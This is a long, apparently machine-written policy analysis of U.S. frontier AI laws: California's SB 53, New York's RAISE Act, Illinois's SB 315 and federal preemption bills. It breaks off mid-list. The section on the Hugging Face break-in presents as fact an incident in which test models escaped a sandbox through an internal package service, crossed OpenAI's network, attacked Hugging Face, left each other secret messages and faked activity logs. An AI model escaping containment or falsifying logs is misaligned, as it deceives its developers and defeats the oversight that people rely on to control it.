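OpenAI and Meta were not on the committee's lists of supporters or opponents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047.

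### What the law requires

SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 computing threshold, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, those with revenue above $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that, by outside estimates, only a few models had passed the computing threshold when Newsom signed the law.

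The duties concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

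| Duty | Who has it | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days | Public |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers | By the time of release | Public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |
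| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Anonymous channel for staff concerns | Large developers | Always open, with monthly updates to the person reporting | Company, including its directors |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

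A company's framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The company can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the type of material removed and keep the full version for five years.

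A smaller frontier developer's transparency report is very short, covering basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders in them. It can put this in the "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to a manager, the attorney general or a federal authority. If the company punishes them for reporting, they can sue. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Other staff must rely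 on California's general whistleblower law.

### Why a published promise is binding

SB 53 is a disclosure law that also requires large developers to follow what they disclose. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to the text in AGORA. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons before it is released. If the company releases a model without those tests, the attorney general can sue for a penalty even if the model turns out to be harmless. This requirement closes the gap the working group had identified, in which a company could break its own safety policy without breaking the law.

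The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company cannot, for example, announce that it has completed tests it never ran. It has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time, even if it turned out to be wrong about a model's safety.

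However, these rules are only as demanding as the framework, which each company writes for itself. The committee described the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer manages catastrophic risks, so a vague framework may carry less legal risk than a precise one. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

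The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and much less for the leading ones. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so they have duties but face no fine under it. In one respect, though, SB 53 is tougher than its predecessor, SB 1047. It lets the attorney general fine a company for a missing document or a broken promise, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed fines only after actual harm or an imminent threat.

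### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had been looking for the answers to the test.

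Assuming that the models had passed 10^26 operations, which is very likely, OpenAI had to report the break-in if it was a *critical safety incident*. SB 53 defines this as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
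- a frontier model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but the provisions on loss of control and on model weights don't apply because they require death or injury, and none was reported. The provision on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying, because the models escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the attack would also have had to cause deaths and injuries on the required scale or over $1 billion in damage, and no reports suggest that it did.

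OpenAI's position is less secure under the deception provision, which requires no injury or damage. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a clear example of deceiving a developer to undermine its monitoring.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the deception provision and covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply unless OpenAI also meant to find out whether the models would hide their activity from their own developer.

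The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. About 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company that nobody had told them to attack, and a similar group might do far more damage to a hospital network or a power grid. But these agents were after test answers, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that its public products have. The missing safeguards are a weaker objection than they seem, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. A court could reasonably decide either way.

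State officials decided that no report was due. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". About two weeks later, METR published its evidence about the logs, which strengthened the case for requiring a report, but the office did not change its view. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

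Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, since that bill required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. The state would still have had to show the increased risk, but it would not have had to prove deception or deal with the exclusion for evaluations.

OpenAI may also have had other duties under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the commitments in their frameworks about models used internally. If OpenAI had promised to monitor its tests in a certain way and failed, it would have violated the law whether or not the attack was reportable.

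### Compliance and enforcement

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but finding out whether the company follows it usually takes inside information. The incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027.

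An independent auditor could supply some of that information. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that SB 1047's mandatory audits could have helped prevent incidents like this one. OpenAI did let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the attack, but it set limits. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. SB 1047's audits would have started in 2026, but the audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would not have helped that year because they would not have started until 2030.

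In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building a programme to hold AI companies accountable, Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, he opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

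On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both claims rest on law much older than SB 53. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

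The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so it would take at least 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the older law applies to business conduct in general, so the state can use it against careless testing without showing that the company broke a promise in its framework or failed to report an incident.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. OpenAI also called for better protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

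*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53, likewise concluded that the state needs fuller information about serious incidents and better ways to assess models. The study defends the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, so its support for the approach is not surprising.

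Newsom's office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the updating procedure is narrower than that suggests. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It is not required to do the same for the definition of a critical safety incident, and only the legislature can change the law.

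## How did New York's RAISE Act lose its deployment ban?

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, when Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The New York bill, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both New York City Democrats, would have let the state ask a court to stop the release of a dangerous model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators replace most of it. The replacement, S8828, which she signed on 27 March 2026, omits the deployment ban and takes much of its wording from California's law.

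### The bill before it reached the governor

The table compares the bill Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the version both houses passed in June (S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly), and the final act.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models, including over $5 million on one | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
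| Release at an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court orders against a violation | Yes | Yes | No express provision |

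The prohibition was one sentence long, and its wording did not change between March and December 2025. The passed text published by the New York State Senate barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided the rule by using a dangerous model only internally.

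Legislators still narrowed the ban by changing the definition of critical harm. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon. In the New York State Senate's introduced text, the harm counted if the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely. By June, those activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the terrorist's conduct had to be a foreseeable result of them. The harm also counted only if a different design, better security or a safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct. This last condition would have caused arguments about models that anyone can download. The developer could say no reasonable design would have stopped a determined user, and the state could answer that keeping the weights private was a security measure.

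The June version also changed the maximum fine for a first violation from 5 per cent of a developer's training costs to a fixed $10 million, and the maximum for later violations from 15 per cent to $30 million. The maximums therefore rose for developers that had spent less than $200 million on training and fell for those that had spent more. For a company that had spent $2 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million.

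Lawyers have disagreed about what else was in the act Hochul signed in December. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists a yearly independent audit and a whistleblower section among the provisions the 2026 amendment removed. Another law firm's alert, Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, also includes the audit, and one in the National Law Review includes the employee protections.

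The passed text contains neither. It required a developer only to review its own protocol every year, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) reported. The 2026 amendment identifies the law it repeals as the one proposed in S6953-B and A6453-B, so Hochul almost certainly signed that version. Cooley seems to have combined two versions, because its description of the original act includes both the fixed fines, which first appear in the June text, and a definition of "large developer" that appears only in the March text.

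Legislators gave up the audits and the whistleblower section before the bill reached Hochul. The reduced bill had bipartisan support, with Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo among its Senate co-sponsors. On the Senate floor, Gounardes compared it to requiring seat belts and airbags in cars, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. The comparison makes a good case for a safety standard, but it also points to the bill's main weakness, which is that there is no agreed test, comparable to a car crash test, for whether a model's risk is unreasonable.

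### The agreement with Hochul

After the vote, technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Hochul proposed changes to scale it back, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). In a memorandum issued with her signature in December, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

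Her objection had some force, because the bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards" and, unlike SB 1047, gave courts no list of factors for judging a developer's care. But vagueness is a reason to add detail, and the agreement removed the standard when legislators could have written such a list.

Hochul also wanted New York's rules to match California's. In her signing announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire), she said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment because it would make expectations clearer for companies operating in several states.

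This option did not exist when New York's legislators voted in June, because SB 53 was then still mainly a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. By December it was a signed law on the same subject as the RAISE Act but with no deployment ban, so Hochul could ask for its terms without appearing to reject regulation altogether.

The two sides settled on a chapter amendment, and Davis Polk describes its passage as a condition of Hochul's approval. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that she signed on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

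Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, and it passed the second chamber on 11 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The 2026 votes are a poor measure of how many members still wanted the ban, because a vote against the amendment was also a vote to break the promise Hochul had relied on when she signed the act.

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, its 90th day as law. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment postponing it, so on paper New York seems to have had a deployment ban for about eight days.

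Both sponsors presented the agreement as a victory in the December announcement. Gounardes called it "an enormous win". Bores said New York now had "the strongest AI transparency law in the country", that it went beyond SB 53 in significant ways, and that supporters had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Neither mentioned the deployment ban they had given up, although Bores's phrase "transparency law" describes the result accurately.

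MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the agreement replaced much of the bill's text with California's but preserved several important provisions. The clearest example is the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Bores's claim to the strongest transparency law is reasonable on deadlines and fines, but SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the final RAISE Act does not.

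In November 2025, Leading the Future also announced that it would campaign against Bores in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Its funders included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The announcement came five months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, and the primary was in June 2026, after Hochul had signed the final text. The campaign could therefore have influenced the act only as a threat during the negotiations, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

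### What replaced the ban

The final act requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and its definition of catastrophic risk are identical to SB 53's. That definition covers harm to more than 50 people. The June version's definition of critical harm started at 100, so the final act is stricter in this respect.

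In the earlier example, a company's tests suggest that its new model could help a user make a biological weapon. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release because the risk was unreasonable. Under the final act, the company must publish a summary of its assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. Its framework must also describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. If the framework permits the release and the company reports honestly, the state has no ground under the act to object. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if the company releases the model in violation of its framework.

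The final act also omits the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, which both earlier versions included. The act leaves other laws intact, so the attorney general may be able to obtain a court order under one of them. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, still opens with legislative findings that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no operative section requires that care.

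The revenue test changes which companies have the main duties. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion, spent $150 million training a frontier model and sold almost nothing. Under the June text it would have been a large developer. Under the final act it need only publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and the attorney general cannot fine it under the act for failing to do either. A fast-growing company also gets some delay, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. But an established company can now qualify even if it trained its only frontier model cheaply, because the act no longer sets a minimum training cost.

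Legislators also dropped the rule on *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The June text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. The final act covers such a model only if its own training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore reproduce much of a frontier model's ability in a smaller model that the act does not cover.

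### Where New York is stricter than California

New York developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot always finish its investigation before reporting, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out, but it can amend the report later. The public can also report suspected incidents.

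But the shorter deadline applies to the same narrow list of incidents as in California. The June text, like SB 1047, had a broader test based on increased risk of critical harm, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Under the final act, New York officials would have to rely on the same provision about deceptive models that California officials decided did not apply. They could interpret it differently, but the act would not require them to.

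A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system. Cooley notes that the department already handles reports of cyber incidents and is an active regulator. Under the June version, incident reports would have gone to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

The office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. It could, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks or give it more information after an incident. SB 53 gives no similar power to the agency that administers it. New York's office probably could not use this power to bring back the deployment ban, since the act authorises rules that carry out its provisions and specifically mentions only more reporting and publication. Large developers must also submit summaries of risks from internal use every three months unless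 the office agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the company can set its own.

New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeated violations, while California's maximum stays at $1 million. For the smallest developer that qualifies as large, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

New York also has a filing rule that SB 53 lacks. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the system. The statement must give the company's business names, addresses, main owners and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 per cent. The developer must renew the statement every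 two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

The rule is much closer to registering a business than to licensing a model, although its wording resembles a licensing rule. A licence normally involves a decision about whether the applicant is fit to do something. A state can refuse or revoke a doctor's licence, for example, and the doctor then cannot practise. The RAISE Act does not let the office reject a developer's statement because the model is dangerous, and the statement need not describe the model's safety at all. The office can ask for more information, but that is different from approving a release.

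The penalty for not filing is also mild. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 a day plus the developer's unpaid share of the costs. A full year of daily fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for any company the rule covers. The attorney general could probably also seek the larger fines, because they apply to large developers that fail to submit a required document. The act does not expressly authorize an order to shut down an unregistered developer's models, and a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would enforce registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

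### Preparing for January 2027

Hochul proposed the office in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Tech:NYC (2026) supported the proposal, saying it would provide a clear and consistent framework. According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act.

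Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee only on 21 September, just over three months before the law takes effect. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director. Staff from the wider department were already working on the act, and more full-time employees were due to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

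The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The department's guidance gives them 30 days after each calendar quarter to submit their internal-use summaries, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. The department does not seem to have proposed formal regulations under the act by late November.

On 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, would lead the unit and that hiring had begun. In September James had also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, but the RAISE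 Act itself does not protect workers whose employers punish them for using the portal.

A new research centre at Binghamton University may provide some of the outside scrutiny that was lost when the audits were removed. It will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It has $55 million in donations and capital. The March 2025 bill would have given auditors a legal right to see unredacted records. The centre has no such right under the final act, so it will have to depend on published documents, the companies' cooperation and whatever DIGIT can share.

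Hochul has said she wants to build on the act. In September she suggested the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems, which would resemble SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Because DIGIT's rulemaking power mainly covers disclosure, a binding kill-switch requirement would probably need another law. DIGIT must recommend any changes to the act in annual reports, starting in 2028.

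## How have other states and the federal government treated the two kinds of law?

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, making Illinois the third state with a law on frontier developers. The law closely follows those of California and New York but adds yearly third-party inspections. A milder Utah bill failed the same year after the White House objected. Congress's first attempt to override state AI laws would have blocked both use restrictions and frontier-model laws. The leading bill in late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would displace much of the three states' frontier laws but leave use restrictions in place.

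### The audit returns in Illinois

Most of the duties in Illinois's SB 315 already exist in California or New York. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before deploying it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's final act has no such protection.

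Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other American law requires of frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's legislators planned audits from 2030 but dropped them, and New York's sponsors dropped theirs before the legislature voted. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day, while the whistleblower rules and a disclosure statement to the state apply a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 will therefore change little in 2027 for a company that already complies with the California and New York laws.

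Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance. If a company had promised outside tests before each release, an auditor could compare the dates of the experts' report and the release to check whether the company released the model first. California officials have no regular way to learn this. But if the company never promised outside tests in its framework, it would pass a compliance audit without them.

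The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 on 27 May, according to the software vendor Airia's blog post *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Five legislators opposed the bill, which includes audits, compared with fifteen in California who had opposed the final version of SB 53, which had none. A likely reason for the difference is that companies already faced most of these duties elsewhere. The Hugging Face break-in cannot explain it, because it happened in July, after the votes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws now form a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models in those states as in the rest of the country.

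Two Californian bills from the 2025–26 session concerned AI auditors and certifiers. The 2025 version of SB 813 let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers and gave certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced that year, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct.

Other states have taken up bills like California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the Michigan bill's sponsor, Representative Sarah Lightner, is a Republican.

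### A Republican bill in Utah

Representative Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, wrote Utah's HB 286. It resembled SB 53, with the same computing threshold and the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

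A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill then died in the Senate. Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back next session.

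The White House called HB 286 unfixable, which ruled out a compromise and suggests that it objected to any state law of this type. Cost is a poor explanation for its opposition because, apart from the child protection plan, the bill required little of the largest developers that California did not already require.

The letter had no legal force, and it probably worked because Republicans control Utah's legislature. Democratic governors signed their bills regardless. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Fiefia's bill did not stop him from defeating a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, although voters may have had many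 other reasons for choosing him.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal measures differ in how much state law they would reach.

| Measure | State laws it targets | State laws it spares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a budget bill, 2025 | Nearly all regulation of AI, for ten years | Generally applicable laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | "Onerous" AI laws | Child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but only in the legislation it called for | Signed |
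| Federal Trade Commission's draft statement, July 2026 | Laws like Colorado's 2024 act on automated decisions | Laws that do not conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for users and deployers, protection of minors, state procurement | In committee |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | Weaker state laws on the same subjects | State laws that protect more | Bill text still to come |

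The 2025 moratorium failed partly because it was so broad. It threatened deepfake and child-safety laws as well as frontier-model bills, which united opponents with very different concerns. The popularity of use restrictions therefore helped protect the states' power to regulate models. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and the use of a person's likeness, but she abandoned the deal because she thought the exceptions were too weak.

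On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but support for those laws was weaker than the margin suggests. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for a moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

President Trump then pursued part of the same goal without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Commerce Department had to identify such laws, including any that violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. This could include the frontier-model laws, because they consist largely of disclosure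 requirements.

Within days of the executive order, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out that such an order can direct federal lawyers and money but cannot repeal a state law. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois followed seven months later. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, but Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 before any court ruled.

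On 20 March 2026, the White House released a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection", while CCIA welcomed its urgency.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about *implied preemption*, the doctrine that federal law can displace a conflicting state law even if Congress doesn't expressly say so. According to the draft, federal law would displace a law like Colorado's to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's view of the law, and a judge could disagree with it.

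### The use restriction Congress did enact

While Congress argued over state AI laws, it passed a use restriction of its own with almost no opposition. The Senate approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Three days later, the House narrowly passed the budget bill containing the moratorium.

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, whether the image is real or a convincing fake. For a fake, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

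Since May 2026, the act has also required a platform that receives a valid request to take down the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC can penalise platforms that fail to comply. California's attempt to make platforms remove election deepfakes failed because of Section 230, but Congress wrote that law and can impose duties that a state cannot.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would use false requests to remove lawful posts, because a platform with two days to decide will often delete a post before checking the request. This is a weakness in the act, which gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting. Still, the platform only has to judge whether a picture is intimate and whether the person in it consented. That is a narrower question than the one raised by a rule on dangerous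 models, which requires someone to judge what strangers might do with a new technology.

Nor did the act replace state law. Most states already had laws on sexual deepfakes, and victims there can still use them.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed a broad bill, the Great American AI Act. Their June 2026 discussion draft combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, and the commission's co-chairs said it could not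 serve as a basis for "productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

On 16 June, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, which included Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year block. They feared that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court against state laws it was never meant to cover. The fear was reasonable, because almost any rule about an AI product can affect how a company develops it.

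The sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That same week, it became known that OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

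The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and much of its definition of catastrophic risk. Unlike in the state bills, a large frontier developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned over $50 million during the previous three years. This would cover some heavily funded companies whose annual revenue is below the states' $500 million threshold, but a start-up with almost no sales would still escape the main duties.

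In several respects the federal duties are stricter than the states':

- Federal officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer decide alone what its framework contains.
- Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois.
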